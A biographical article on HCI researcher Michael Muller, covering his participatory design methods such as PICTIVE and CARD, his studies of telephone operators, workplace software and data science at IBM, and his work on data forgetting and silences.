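# Michael Muller: a career in participatory design and human-AI research

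## Training, posts, professional service and awards

Michael Muller is an American researcher in human-computer interaction who became known for his work in participatory design, the practice of designing a system together with the people who will use it or whose lives it will change. He trained as a cognitive psychologist and then worked for telephone and computer companies for about four decades, spending the longest period at IBM Research, from 1999 to 2025. SIGCHI (2018), the field's main professional body, credited him with helping to bring the methods and theory of participatory design from Europe to North America when it elected him to its academy. At IBM he studied how employees use social software and how data scientists work, and from about 2019 he turned to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content.

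Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Its methods come as much from psychology and social science as from computer science. Researchers run experiments on prototypes, watch people at work and interview them. SIGCHI is the HCI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a worldwide society of computing researchers and professionals. Its main conference, CHI, first met in 1982, a year before Muller finished his doctorate. UC Irvine's *Gillian Hayes Inducted into SIGCHI Academy* (2024) describes CHI as the premier conference on the subject. Conferences are unusually important in HCI. A paper in the CHI proceedings is peer reviewed and counts as a full publication, so the people who organize the reviewing have considerable influence over what the field accepts as research.

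Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how groups work together through computers, and also the name of a yearly conference. A CSCW researcher is more likely to ask why half a department stopped updating its shared calendar than whether one person can find a command in a menu, as an HCI researcher might. Much of Muller's work at IBM belongs to this field.

Participatory design is partly a set of methods and partly a claim about who should have a say. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices, and researchers joined with trade unions to give employees some control over the systems that would change their jobs. The political argument was that democracy should extend to the workplace, and the practical one was that people who do a job know things about it that a visiting designer does not. *Computers and Democracy*,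 a 1987 collection by Gro Bjerknes, Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, is subtitled "a Scandinavian challenge", and Muller still cites it in *Human Centered AI*, alongside Ehn's 1988 book *Work-Oriented Design of Computer Artifacts*. In his account, classical participatory design has two phases: workers and designers design something together, and then, after someone has built it, the workers use it in their jobs.

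Muller practiced participatory design from inside companies, whereas the Scandinavian projects had unions as partners. Every post he lists before 2026 was with a corporate employer.

### Degrees and posts

Muller gives the following dates for his degrees and his employers.

| Years | Institution | Degree or work |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Columbia University | Bachelor's degree in psychology |
| 1978 | Rutgers University | Master's degree in psychology |
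| 1983 | Rutgers University | Doctorate in cognitive psychology |
| 1983–84 | IBM | First period at the company |
| 1984–91 | Bellcore | Telephone industry research |
| 1991–97 | U S WEST Advanced Technologies | Telephone industry research |
| 1997–98 | Microsoft | Software industry |
| 1999–2025 | IBM Research, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Workplace software, data science, generative AI |
| By January 2026 | None | Independent researcher |

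Bellcore, short for Bell Communications Research, opened in 1984 as the shared laboratory of the seven regional companies created when AT&T's national telephone monopoly broke up. U S WEST was one of the seven, so Muller's move there in 1991 took him from the laboratory to one of its owners. His best-known design methods date from these years.

Some papers from his second period at IBM list his affiliation as "Lotus Research", which was part of IBM. IBM bought Lotus Development, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1995. The Lotus research group stayed in Cambridge and kept the Lotus name for some years.

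Muller's exact rank at IBM is unclear, so "researcher" is the safe description. According to SIGCHI, he joined the Collaborative User Experience group and later chaired a team for inventors in the Cognitive User Experience group. His biography for a CHI 2019 workshop describes him as a researcher at IBM Research AI who studied data science work and collaborated with data science workers to design future tools. IBM Research's staff directory, *People*, lists many of his colleagues with a title such as Research Scientist or Research Staff Member, but beside his name it lists three topics instead: human-centered AI, generative AI and social justice.

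Muller lists no employer after IBM and calls himself an independent researcher in human-centered AI, HCI and critical computing. In one current project, he and his colleagues are studying how several AI agents with contrasting views might help a person think through a question of values. Muller wrote that they planned to revise the work in response to reviewers and resubmit it later in 2026.

Counts of Muller's publications vary widely. The online bibliography *Michael J. Muller* lists at least 235 papers from 1988 to 2024. AMiner, an index that software compiles from publishers and the open internet, gives both 541 and 537 on the same page. Neither source gives a clean count of distinct works. Even the shorter bibliography lists some papers twice, including a 2019 study of how data scientists work with domain experts, which appears as both a preprint and a journal article. He has probably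 published a couple of hundred papers over some thirty-five years, nearly all of them with co-authors.

### Honors

SIGCHI elected Muller to the CHI Academy, now called the SIGCHI Academy, in 2018 as one of eight new members. The academy honors people who have made substantial contributions to HCI, and members are elected after nomination and review. Aarhus University's *Niklas Elmqvist and Kaj Grønbæk Inducted into the ACM SIGCHI Academy* ranks election among the highest honors in the field. Classes remain small, with ten members in 2024.

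The criteria in SIGCHI's *CHI Academy* are cumulative contributions to the field, impact through new research directions or innovations, influence on the work of others, and reasonably active participation in the SIGCHI community. The last criterion means the academy recognizes more than research, and Muller's citation fits it well, since about a third of the text concerns service.

SIGCHI's citation begins with participatory design. It credits Muller with developing methods (CARD, PICTIVE and participatory heuristic evaluation), with a theoretical contribution called "ethnocritical heuristics", and with taxonomies and handbook chapters that set out the range of participatory methods for others to use. SIGCHI says he "helped" carry the practice across the Atlantic, not that he did so alone. Part of that effort was a 1993 article on participatory design that he and Sarah Kuhn published in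 *Communications of the ACM*, which reaches ACM's whole membership and not just its HCI specialists.

SIGCHI's citation next covers Muller's work at IBM, where he and his colleagues studied the social software that employees used to share files, save bookmarks, find one another and run online communities. They extended this work to one of the first forms of crowdfunding inside an organization. It also covers their findings on the roles that employees choose for themselves in such systems, including what lurkers, who read without posting, contribute.

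Awarding bodies write citations to praise the recipient, so a citation is good evidence of what senior colleagues valued but weak evidence of how well any particular method worked. The academy elected Muller for participatory design, workplace software and service, before he did most of the AI work that newer readers are likely to meet first. He dates the start of his generative AI research to 2019–2020, and the data science studies in his bibliography begin in 2019.

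By April 2018 Muller was also an ACM Distinguished Scientist. This is one form of ACM's Distinguished Member grade, which also has versions for engineers and educators. ACM (2016) requires at least fifteen years of professional experience and either significant accomplishments or a significant impact on computing, and it limits the grade to 10% of members. The grade ranks above Senior Member, which recognizes the top quarter of professional members, and below Fellow, for which a candidate should be in the top 1%. Muller received it between 2006, when ACM created the grade, and April 2018, but not in 2016, because his name is not on that year's list of 45.

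IBM gives the title of Master Inventor to employees who have a strong patent record, coach other inventors and help assess the ideas that colleagues submit. According to SIGCHI, Muller received this recognition repeatedly. He also chaired an Invention Development Team at IBM. The title reflects his standing within the company and has little bearing on the scholarly merit of his research.

### Professional service

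Muller's committee work has reflected an interest in whom computing serves since early on. His bibliography includes a 1997 CHI contribution, "Toward an HCI Research and Practice Agenda Based on Human Needs and Social Responsibility", and a longer version appeared in the SIGCHI Bulletin the next year. In its citation, SIGCHI mentions workshops on that theme, a series of CHI paper sessions called "HCI for All", and an invitation to moderate a panel on social justice at the CSCW conference.

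The most lasting result of this interest may be a change in how CHI reviews papers. Researchers submit each paper to a subcommittee of reviewers with a common specialty, who decide what counts as a sound method and a worthwhile question. Muller co-founded the subcommittee on Critical and Sustainable Computing and Social Justice and later served as one of its co-chairs, including for CHI 2023. A critique of a technology, or a study of the people it harms, can now go to reviewers who work on such questions, where before it might have gone to specialists in interface techniques. A separate subcommittee could also lead the rest of the conference to leave those questions to others.

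Among smaller conferences, Muller lists himself as technical program chair of the Participatory Design Conference, GROUP (ACM's conference on supporting group work) and several meetings of the Human Computer Interaction Consortium. According to a biography from his IBM years, reproduced on AMiner, he held the GROUP post in 2016 and was papers co-chair of the European CSCW conference in 2019. He also chaired subcommittees for the ACM conference on Designing Interactive Systems. According to the same biography, he also worked outside HCI, leading a workshop on human-centered AI for two years at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and reviewing papers for ethical problems there and at FAccT, ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

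Muller co-chaired two programs for newcomers to the field, the CHI Early Career Symposium and the Student Reviewer Mentoring program at CSCW. The mentoring program teaches students to review papers, a skill that doctoral programs often leave them to learn alone. CSCW relies on volunteer reviewers, so it also benefits from having more people who can review well.

Outside ACM, Muller served for three years on a committee on human-systems integration at the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science and engineering. Human-systems integration means considering the people who will operate and maintain a large system while engineers are still designing it. Its aim is close to that of participatory design, but it does not share that field's origins in union politics. Muller contributed expertise on participatory and qualitative analysis to a book that came out of the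 committee's work.

Muller sits on both SIGCHI committees that deal with conduct. One is the Research Ethics Committee, which advises on ethical issues that arise during research. He was already a member in 2018 and still was in June 2026, according to SIGCHI's *All Committees*.

The other committee is SIGCHI CARES, which supports people who have experienced discrimination or harassment in connection with SIGCHI's events or publications. SIGCHI formed it in January 2020 with fourteen members. An established member of the community listens to the person in confidence, then helps them use the formal reporting procedures of SIGCHI and ACM, which CARES does not replace. Its remit also includes policies on plagiarism and the abuse of power in academic publishing, such as coercion of an author. Members must break confidentiality and alert the authorities in certain cases of imminent danger, such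 as a threat of violence or harm to children.

The CARES committee depends on people knowing and trusting its members, so it assigns representatives to individual conferences. Some attend in person, and others answer by email. Muller has served as liaison to several conferences. He co-chaired the committee with Celine Latulipe for a time, and in June 2026 SIGCHI listed Latulipe, Karrie Karahalios and Muller as co-chairs.

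## Design methods developed with workers, 1984 to 1998

Muller introduced PICTIVE (Plastic Interface for Collaborative Technology Initiatives through Video Exploration) at the CHI conference in 1991, while he worked at Bellcore. It is a procedure for using paper to design a computer screen. The system's future users sit at a table with its developers, and together they draw, cut and rearrange the paper screen while a video camera records the session.

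Muller chose paper because almost everyone can use it equally well. *Designing a Groupware Implementation of a Manual Participatory Design Process* (Muller, Smith and colleagues, 1992) makes an exception only for people with certain disabilities. Design teams could already build quick prototypes in software, but only the software professionals were fluent with the tools. Users had to ask someone else to try out their ideas, a disadvantage that scissors and markers mostly remove.

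### A PICTIVE session

The participants are users, developers, human factors workers (specialists in fitting systems to people), marketers and anyone else with a stake in the design. They work on a shared surface that everyone can always see, using colored paper, markers, Post-it notes, removable labels, scissors and sometimes pieces made for the project, such as pre-printed icons or window borders. A participant may also put down a printed report from the current job for the group to redesign directly. The materials are deliberately rough because the Bellcore group had found that people were more willing to change something that looked unfinished.

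The camera records the design as it changes, including the hands that move the pieces. Most sessions end with a recorded walkthrough of the result, which serves as the session's minutes. The developers then build from the tape and the paper.

Suppose a team is designing a window that asks a repair clerk to confirm canceling a customer's repair order. A developer uses a sheet of paper as the window and adds two labels as buttons, "OK" and "Cancel". The clerk objects that "Cancel" could mean canceling the repair or backing out of the cancellation. The clerk rewrites one label as "Keep this order" while a colleague rewrites the other as "Cancel this order" and a third person changes the question above them. The clerk then puts a printed work order on the table and explains that nobody should decide without seeing the appointment time, so the developer adds that field. To show when the window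 should appear, someone covers it with a hand, then lifts the hand. This example is invented, but Muller and his colleagues reported both the simultaneous rewriting and this use of a hand from real sessions.

In an early session, eight users improving a printed report split into two groups and produced conflicting designs. Muller then limited how long people could work apart. Distance was a harder problem, because if teams in several cities each improve on the last team's design, it is unclear when anyone should stop. The Bellcore group therefore built TelePICTIVE, a version for networked workstations, and used PICTIVE to design it. They soon found that the software lacked some advantages of paper. An on-screen pointer could not cover a window as a hand could, and the color menu opened on only one person's screen, so the group could not discuss a color before someone had applied it. In 1992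 they did not yet have enough data to judge whether TelePICTIVE was usable or useful.

Muller and colleagues reported "considerable success" with PICTIVE on a number of products and projects, and Muller reviewed a year of its use at Bellcore through five short case studies. These are practitioners' accounts of their own projects. They are good evidence that a mixed group can run a PICTIVE session and that developers can work from the results.

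### CARD and the flow of a job

CARD (Collaborative Analysis of Requirements and Design) is a method for examining a job before designing screens for it, so that a group doesn't perfect a screen the job does not need. SIGCHI credits Muller with developing it, but Muller wrote in 2001 that his colleague Leslie Tudor originated the technique in 1992 and refined it the next year. Muller was one of her co-authors on the first papers and kept revising the method at U S WEST, Microsoft and Lotus.

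In *Collecting and Validating Stories from and with End-Users*, Muller (2003) described the materials as pieces of cardboard about the size of playing cards. Each card stands for one component of someone's work, which may be a screen, a conversation, a meeting, a goal, a judgment or an unpleasant surprise. The team lays the cards out in order, writes on them and makes new ones when none fits. For a telephone operator, a row might start with the caller's question, followed by a guess at what the caller means, a search, a failed search and a second question. The finished poster presents the job as a story that both workers and executives can read.

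CARD covers the sequence of a whole task, including the mental steps, while PICTIVE covers what is on a particular screen and how a person uses it. Muller and his colleagues used the two together and called the combination "bifocal". Other researchers adapted the cards to their own settings. One team shared no language with the people whose work it was studying, so it made a picture-based version. According to Muller, the posters led to decisions "of large commercial value", though he gave no figures.

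### Participatory heuristic evaluation

Heuristic evaluation is a cheap way to find faults in an existing interface. In the version Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich published in 1990, a few experts explore the interface with a short list of rules of thumb, such as "prevent errors", and say aloud each problem they notice. Muller's participatory version includes users among the evaluators and adds rules about the work the interface should support.

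*Validating an Extension to Participatory Heuristic Evaluation* (Muller, McClard and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of the method on a tutoring system for telephone company service representatives. Five human factors experts and three people who knew the job inspected the system using ten established heuristics and three new ones: respect the user's skills, make the experience pleasurable, and support quality work. They found 247 separate problems, which they turned into 89 recommendations. The developers accepted 87% of these and implemented 72%.

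A human factors specialist on the team then judged which heuristics each problem fell under. Of the problems, 15% fell only under the three new heuristics, 33% only under the ten old ones, and 52% under both. That averages 5.0% per new heuristic and 3.3% per old one, although team members rated the problems found only through the new heuristics as slightly less important. The results support adding the three heuristics, but they do not show what the three users contributed, because no group of experts inspected the system without the users.

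### Ethnocritical heuristics

The "ethnocritical heuristics" that SIGCHI praised are questions for analysts to ask about their own position. Muller presented them at a conference in Aarhus in 1995, drawing on Arnold Krupat's ethnocriticism, a theory of how to stay aware of both cultures at the frontier between them. In *Translation in HCI*, Muller (1997) described the analyst as a translator who carries knowledge from the users' workplace to the software team, across differences of power as well as vocabulary. A requirements document can change the users' meaning, just as translating a word into another language and back may not produce the original word.

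In *HCI as Translation Work*, Muller (2004) asked whose language a project should treat as authoritative. If a system supports an existing job, the users' terms may be essential, but if it is meant to create a new way of working, those terms may bring back the old solutions. Muller held that the question has no general answer but that analysts should still ask it. They should also ask who is speaking for the users, and whether the analysis takes place among the developers, at the users' workplace or somewhere between. He gave the example of a confusing interface that developers try to fix with manuals and training, which makes the users change while the system stays the same.

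The value of these questions depends on whether they lead an analyst to notice something. They do not produce a count of faults, so nobody can score them the way Muller's team scored the usability rules. Muller's best case for them came from telephone operators.

### Telephone operators as knowledge workers

Directory assistance operators looked up telephone numbers for callers. At U S WEST the average call took less than half a minute, and there were so many calls that saving even a tenth of a second on each was worthwhile. Earlier researchers had described the operator as an intermediary between a caller and a database. In *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, Muller, Carr and colleagues (1995) examined what the operators themselves contributed.

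Company trainers and a human factors specialist first mapped the job with CARD and PICTIVE. The researchers said this stage was not participatory because no operators took part. Representatives of the operators' union, the Communications Workers of America, checked the map, and the union then recruited ten operators for the main study. In autumn 1993 the researchers videotaped an hour of each operator's live calls. Each operator watched the tape and explained what was happening, and the team analyzed fifty calls per operator.

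By "knowledge work" they meant work that drew on the operator's own expertise, such as knowledge of neighborhoods, schools or the structure of government agencies. When one caller garbled a request for "vital statistics", the operator asked whether the caller meant birth records. Another operator asked whether an offense had been a moving violation, because the answer determined which court to look up.

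| Operators observed | Calls | Method | Calls with knowledge work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, directory assistance, 1993 | 500 | Videotape and operators' comments | 53% |
| Eight, directory assistance at a second office, 1994 | 410 | Live scoring | 41% |
| One, toll and assistance, 1994 | 128 | Live scoring | 38% |

The researchers defined the categories, so the percentages depend on what they chose to count. The company and the union were already writing "knowledge worker" descriptions for other jobs, and both had reason to welcome the result. Still, the finding does not look specific to one office, because the second office was 700 miles from the first and had different equipment and working practices. Live scoring also probably missed some of the subtler cases there.

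The toll operator's calls help explain why earlier research had reached a different conclusion. Toll operators place calls and arrange billing, and other researchers had predicted the timing of their work very successfully by treating it as a set of routine steps. Only 17% of the calls in which this operator simply completed a connection involved knowledge work. The earlier models probably fitted these simple calls well but left out most of the others, such as one in which the operator used news of a forest fire in Montana to help a customer reach someone on the far side of it.

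Designers of automatic directory assistance planned for callers to give two pieces of information, a locality and a name. In more than half of the 1993 calls, customers volunteered something else as well, and knowledge work was significantly more common in those calls. The same association fell just short of statistical significance at the second office. Muller and colleagues warned that a system that recognized only the two standard items would lose a clue that operators appeared to use. They suggested that this hidden skill might explain why two earlier predictions of how new technology would affect directory calls had been very inaccurate.

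But they did not test an automated system, and they did not know how the operators' skill affected callers' opinion of the service. Their figures are also compatible with partial automation, since 47% of the 1993 calls showed no knowledge work. Muller (1999) noted in *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators* that the project itself involved adding more voice recognition to the operators' work. In that paper he applied the ethnocritical heuristics to the disagreement between the two groups of analysts, and concluded that invisibility came from the analysts' perspective and not from the work. That seems right as far as it goes, because a model made of routine steps has no place to record an operator working out what a caller meant.

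### The third space

While developing his own methods, Muller also collected other people's. He co-edited the proceedings of the 1992 Participatory Design Conference, and in 1993 he and Sarah Kuhn edited a selection of its papers as a special issue of *Communications of the ACM*, accompanied by their article on the field. That year he and his colleagues also published a taxonomy of participatory practices, which they expanded in 1997 into a long survey for a handbook.

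The taxonomy sorts methods by whose "turf" the work takes place on. At one end, users enter the developers' world, for example to try out a software prototype. At the other, developers enter the users' world, for example to observe them at work. A team that has only invited users to its own laboratory can use the taxonomy to find other methods to try.

Muller later became more interested in the methods that fell in the middle. In *Participatory Design*, a handbook chapter subtitled "The Third Space in HCI", he borrowed an idea from the cultural theorist Homi Bhabha. Bhabha wrote about colonized people who live between their own culture and the one imposed on them, and who create a third culture out of both, where people can question the assumptions of either side. Muller drew an analogy with software, arguing that most HCI methods move information in one direction at a time. Analysts take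 requirements from users, deliver a system and then collect data on how the users manage. The professionals seldom get a chance to learn something they did not know they needed to know. In Muller's view, design goes better in a setting that belongs to neither group, where both have to explain themselves and agree on new terms.

The third space can be a workshop, a game, a play or a paper prototype, and need not be a neutral room. PICTIVE fits this description well, since a table covered with paper is neither a programmer's workstation nor a clerk's desk. The physical location still matters. The chapter cites two designers, Pedersen and Buur, who found that users took a more general view when they met at the designers' company and felt more at ease in their own workplace, where the tools were at hand.

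The analogy is useful for choosing a method, but the evidence behind it is selective. In the second edition, Muller limited the survey to methods that people had shown to work in real situations, and labeled the advantages of each one "claimed benefits". Such a survey can give practitioners workable procedures, but it can't show how often those procedures fail or whether a team would have done as well with careful interviews and ordinary usability tests. Testing the latter would require comparing similar teams working on the same problem with and without users as co-designers, which none of Muller's studies from these years did.

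### The objection about politics

Some of the field's Scandinavian founders thought that practitioners like Muller had kept the techniques but dropped their purpose. Pelle Ehn in 1993 and Morten Kyng in 1998 criticized what they called a "harmony perspective", in which designers fit participation into ordinary company procedures without confronting the conflict between workers and employers. A clerk in a PICTIVE session can move any button on the screen, but the method gives the clerk no say in whether the company should install the system or who will lose a job because of it.

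Muller reported this criticism in his own surveys. In the third edition of the handbook chapter, he and Allison Druin, a specialist in designing technology with children, listed his work among the approaches criticized. In *Participatory Design*, Muller and Druin replied that class conflict had been a productive organizing principle where unions were powerful, and that practitioners in countries with weaker labor movements had worked instead from gaps between present conditions and a better future. They conceded that extending the field to children and people with disabilities might look like a "further dilution" of its commitment to labor, but hoped it would eventually bring more people into design and create "new alliances for change".

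This explains the form North American practice took, but it does not show that workers gained power from it. The operator study comes closest to showing that they did, because the union chose the participants and checked the results, and the findings gave the union grounds to argue that its members' work was skilled. Muller acknowledged that analysts were not neutral in such matters, and listed the "class loyalties" they often share with software professionals and executives among the ethical problems of HCI work.

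## Field studies and interviews at IBM: workplace software and data science

After Muller returned to IBM in 1999, he spent less time designing new software with workers and more time studying software that employees already used. In *Motivations for Social Networking at Work* (2008), Joan DiMicco, Muller and colleagues examined a social networking site open only to IBM staff. Employees used it to get closer to colleagues they knew slightly and to reach others they did not know. Some wanted personal contact, some hoped to help their careers, and some were campaigning for their projects.

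Five years later, in *Crowdfunding inside the Enterprise* (2013), Muller, Werner Geyer and colleagues described a trial that gave such campaigners access to money. On an intranet site, 511 employees of IBM's Research Division could propose projects and decide how to divide company funds among them. Participation was high. Proposals met both individual and organizational needs, and people found many new collaborators in other departments through the site. Participants also described collective motives, such as helping their project group or the company.

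The trial had no comparison group, so a manager with the same budget might have chosen equally useful projects. It also took place in a research laboratory, where people with proposals are easy to find. Muller and his co-authors asked for further trials comparing crowdfunding with other ways of supporting employees' ideas.

Q. Vera Liao, who also worked with Muller on design fictions, led a field study of a human resources chatbot, published in ACM's *Proceedings of the 2018 CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems*. Employees played with the chatbot as well as asking it for information, and the researchers used statistical models to find conversational signs of how satisfied they were.

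### How data scientists shape their data

Data science uses statistics and machine learning to draw conclusions from data. People often describe it as a fixed sequence in which a team obtains data, cleans it, fits a model and reports the result. For a study published in 2019, Muller, Dakuo Wang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 21 data science professionals to learn what they did with data along the way. The researchers distinguished five ways of treating data, by how much a person intervenes: taking it as given, capturing it, curating it, designing it and creating it.

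A hypothetical hospital analyst might accept an admissions file as it stands. Deciding which readings a bedside monitor should store is capture, dropping patients who stayed less than a day is curation, and combining height and weight into one measure is design. If nobody has recorded which patients were frail, a doctor may have to read the files and add that information, which creates new data. The scheme does not show how common each practice is, but in four of the five, someone decides what the data will be.

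Several companies were already selling software to take over parts of this work. Automated machine learning, or "AutoAI", can prepare a dataset, build new columns from existing ones, try many models and rank the results. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, Wang, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2019) asked 20 IBM data scientists what they thought of it. They found the interviewees through colleagues and showed them a demonstration. Eleven had heard of such tools before, but only five had tried one.

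Many interviewees liked the idea of getting a first model quickly, and nearly all thought automation was coming. "AutoAI is the future," one said. "I hate it, but it is the future." Another had tried a tool on a problem his team had already solved. The tool's model scored better, so the team rewrote its own, but he had not used the tool since. He wondered whether using it felt like cheating, or whether he was afraid of putting himself out of a job.

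Most interviewees expected to keep their jobs because they knew things that were not in the data. More than half worked in healthcare, where one emergency room visit may appear in insurance claims as a set of billing codes, and someone has to know which codes belong together. One interviewee said that hospitals preferred a model from the published literature even if the data scientist had built a better one, so a tool that searched for the highest accuracy could be solving the wrong problem.

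One manager among the interviewees, however, expected companies to need fewer data scientists, and asked who would want to keep paying them $200,000 a year to repeat the same steps. Wang and colleagues recommended designing the tools to assist data scientists, not replace them. Most of the interviewees, who had a stake in the outcome, wanted the same. The researchers acknowledged that executives and clients might disagree, and that most of the interviewees were guessing about a technology they had never used.

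The 2019 tools mainly automated a standard sequence of steps for building a model, whereas current AI agents can write and run code for a whole analysis. A language model can also suggest which billing codes make up an emergency visit, so one of the interviewees' best examples is now weaker. Their point still holds for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as one clinic's habit of using the same code for two procedures.

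### Who works with whom

The AutoAI study covered only people with "data scientist" in their job title. For *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (2020), Zhang, Muller and Wang also wanted to hear from managers, subject experts and the people who explain results to clients. Between January and April 2019 they surveyed 183 IBM employees recruited through the company's online discussion channels about data science.

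In three of the five roles, at least 95% of respondents said they collaborated. The lowest figure, for subject experts, was 87%. These percentages may be too high for data science workers in general, because people who join discussion channels are probably more sociable about their work than others.

Managers and communicators were active in planning a project and in evaluating and presenting the results, but were largely absent while others prepared the data and built the model. They also had little part in checking for bias, which teams treated as a technical matter, although managers and communicators may know the most about policy requirements.

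The survey also asked which tools people used at each stage. During feature engineering, when a team builds new columns for its model, few respondents named any tool for writing documents, and live discussion fell to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that teams did not appear to be explicitly recording their decisions. This evidence is indirect, because most respondents said they wrote notes in their code, which would not show up as a document tool.

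Thirteen respondents relied mainly on Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with written explanation. Eleven of them expected someone to reuse their code, but only six expected anyone to reuse their data. Among all respondents whose tools the researchers could classify, roughly a quarter to a third did not label the columns of their datasets.

Collaboration could also be frustrating. Yaoli Mao, Wang, Muller and colleagues had interviewed data scientists and biomedical scientists who worked on the same projects. The biomedical scientists treated their first question as tentative and changed it when results came in. The data scientists had worked hard to answer the original question and felt that the biomedical scientists were wasting their time.

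All the survey respondents worked for IBM, and Zhang and colleagues warned that company culture might have influenced their choice of tools. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), which cites Muller's studies among others, objects more broadly that most research on machine-learning practice had come from wealthy technology companies and universities, whose resources smaller organizations cannot match. A three-person charity, for example, may have no separate manager, communicator and engineer, so findings about misunderstandings between these roles may not apply to it.

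### Labels as something people make

A model that sorts records into categories usually learns from examples that people have already labeled. Machine-learning teams call these labels the "ground truth". Researchers had often studied the online workers who label data in bulk, but had paid less attention to projects that need specialists. Muller, Wolf and colleagues' 2021 paper *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* reported on interviews about labeling teams that included specialists.

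They found three patterns, which they called principled, iterative and improvisational. Suppose a team is sorting repair requests. A principled team defines "urgent" and "routine" before starting and keeps those definitions. An iterative team expects to revise its categories, and may add "dangerous" after the first few hundred requests. An improvisational team may finish sorting and then learn that the client wants "urgent" to include every request from a large customer. In the study, clients sometimes imposed requirements after a team had labeled everything.

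A high accuracy score therefore shows only that a model agrees with the labels, which may reflect a client's last-minute request as much as an expert's judgment. Muller and his colleagues also worked on tools that propose labels for people to check. These can speed up labeling, but people may accept wrong suggestions.

Högberg (2026) develops a similar view by treating "ground truth" as a countable noun. A project could have produced several ground truths, depending on whom the team observed, what it recorded, who defined the categories and who applied them. Teams often do not report these choices. Other recent research uses statistical models to distinguish disagreements caused by difficult items from those caused by differences between labelers. These models can also allow for more than one right answer on subjects such as hate speech.

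### The forgettance stack

In 2022 Muller, Cecilia Aragon, Shion Guha, Marina Kogan and Gina Neff published *Human-Centered Data Science*, which Muller calls the field's first textbook. Researchers in this field study data science as work done by people, and they also consider the people the data describe. The book includes detailed examples of how even well-intentioned analysts can introduce bias while preparing data.

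Building on this point, Muller and Strohmayer (2022) argued in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* that each step of data work adds assumptions, and that the people who do the next step usually receive the altered data without the reasons for the changes. They called the result a "forgettance stack" because each layer of work covers the one below it.

For example, a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan and believes that a steady work history is a good sign. The applicants are invented, but comparing weeks worked with weeks lived is one of the paper's examples.

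| Applicant | Weeks since turning 18 | Of these, weeks in school | Weeks worked, from payroll records | Share worked, as given to the model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 208 | 156 | 104 | 100% | Reliable |
| Ben | 1,040 | 0 | 936 | 90% | Reliable |
| Carla | 1,040 | 208 | Blank | 50% | Unreliable |
| Dev | 2,080 | 0 | 208 | Removed | None |

1. **Planning.** The team decides to count paid work, so years spent caring for a parent do not count.
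2. **Choosing the data.** Asking every applicant would be slow, so the team uses payroll records instead. Dev ran a market stall for most of his life, but the records show only 208 weeks of work.
3. **Cleaning.** An analyst fills Carla's blank with the average of the other three figures, 416 weeks.
4. **Curating.** A second analyst sees a 58-year-old with four years of work, assumes it is a mistake and deletes Dev. Carla's figure still depends partly on his. Without him the average would have been 520, but nothing in the file shows that 416 is an average.
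5. **Feature engineering.** A third analyst divides weeks worked by weeks available for work, leaving out time in school. Ana worked while she studied, so her result is an impossible 200%, and the analyst caps it at 100%. If the analyst had counted her school weeks, she would have scored 50%.
6. **Labeling.** Three loan officers judge each remaining applicant. They split two to one on Carla, and the file keeps only the majority's answer.

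The model is then trained on three tidy rows, from which it can learn to treat people with a low share of weeks worked as unreliable. The people training it can't see that Carla's share came from other people's work histories, or that Dev ever applied.

Muller and Strohmayer were concerned that data workers often cannot recover what they have forgotten. They accepted that some forgetting is necessary, since nobody could build a model while thinking about every earlier decision. Programmers hide complexity too, but they can usually open a function's source code to see what it does. Notebooks could preserve the reasons for changes to data, but another research team had examined a million of them and found little written explanation. Analysts also try several treatments of the same data, so even the surviving code may not show which one produced the final file.

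The paper is a conceptual argument and gives no estimate of how often a forgotten step changes a model's decisions. A careful analyst would add a column to mark Carla's figure as an estimate. But it's plausible that many don't, given how many people in the 2020 survey had left their columns unlabeled.

### Remedies and data silences

Muller and Strohmayer proposed two additions to data tools. The first is a change history that records each alteration and, where appropriate, the reason for it and who made it. In the example, it would mark Carla's 416 weeks as an average. The second is a running tally of the people an analyst includes and excludes, broken down by characteristics such as race or gender, with a warning when exclusions pass a limit the analyst has set. A tally by age would have shown that the only applicant over 50 had just been dropped from the data.

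They did not want managers to use these records for surveillance, so analysts could identify their own changes, but everyone else would see them anonymously. They expected the tally to be easy to set up. Getting people to write down their reasons would probably be harder, since notebooks already have space for explanations and analysts often leave it empty. Zhang and colleagues had also cautioned that teams might not welcome tools that exposed each member's contribution.

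Two years later, Muller (2024), in *Data Silences*, asked for histories that would also record when each change happened and what uncertainties remained. The paper, which won a best paper award, takes its title from Mimi Onuoha's idea of blank spots in places that are otherwise full of data. Muller sorted these silences into four groups:

- **Inadvertent silences** arise without any particular motive, as when an analyst discards columns that seem irrelevant and later treats the rest as the whole story.
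- **Silences as care** protect people, for example by removing details that could identify someone in danger.
- **Repressive silences** deny people's experience or identity. A form that accepts only "male" or "female" can do this.
- **Obliviating silences** hide evidence of harm. His example is the suppression of records about Indigenous children whom authorities took from their parents and sent to residential schools.

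The 2022 paper had used three groups and classed several protective silences as "ambivalent". One of its examples was an Afghan translator who burned the documents that proved he had worked for the United States. Burning them made him safer from the Taliban, but he might have needed them to get a visa, so the earlier label fits his case better than "care" does.

Better records would help most with inadvertent silences, where analysts would want to know what they had lost. Such records would do little to stop an institution from deliberately hiding its past, and a complete history could endanger someone who needed to stay out of the data.

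*Memory Undone* (2026), a report on work in progress, also treats forgetting as both useful and harmful. It presents remembering and forgetting in data systems as practices that institutions organize, not only as failures of individual memory. Muller has extended his own argument to the sciences. In 2025 he and a co-author wrote "parables" that use episodes from the history of science to illustrate ways of preparing data and the problems they can cause. Reviewers asked for a stronger analysis, and the two planned to resubmit the work in 2026.

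## Experiments and arguments about generative AI

Muller's data studies examined choices people make before anyone trains a model. He and Q. Vera Liao also proposed a way for affected people to debate a system's values before anyone builds it. They used design fiction, which tells a story about an imagined technology to examine its consequences and the values behind it. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019), Liao and Muller made the method participatory by leaving the story unfinished and asking potential users to complete it.

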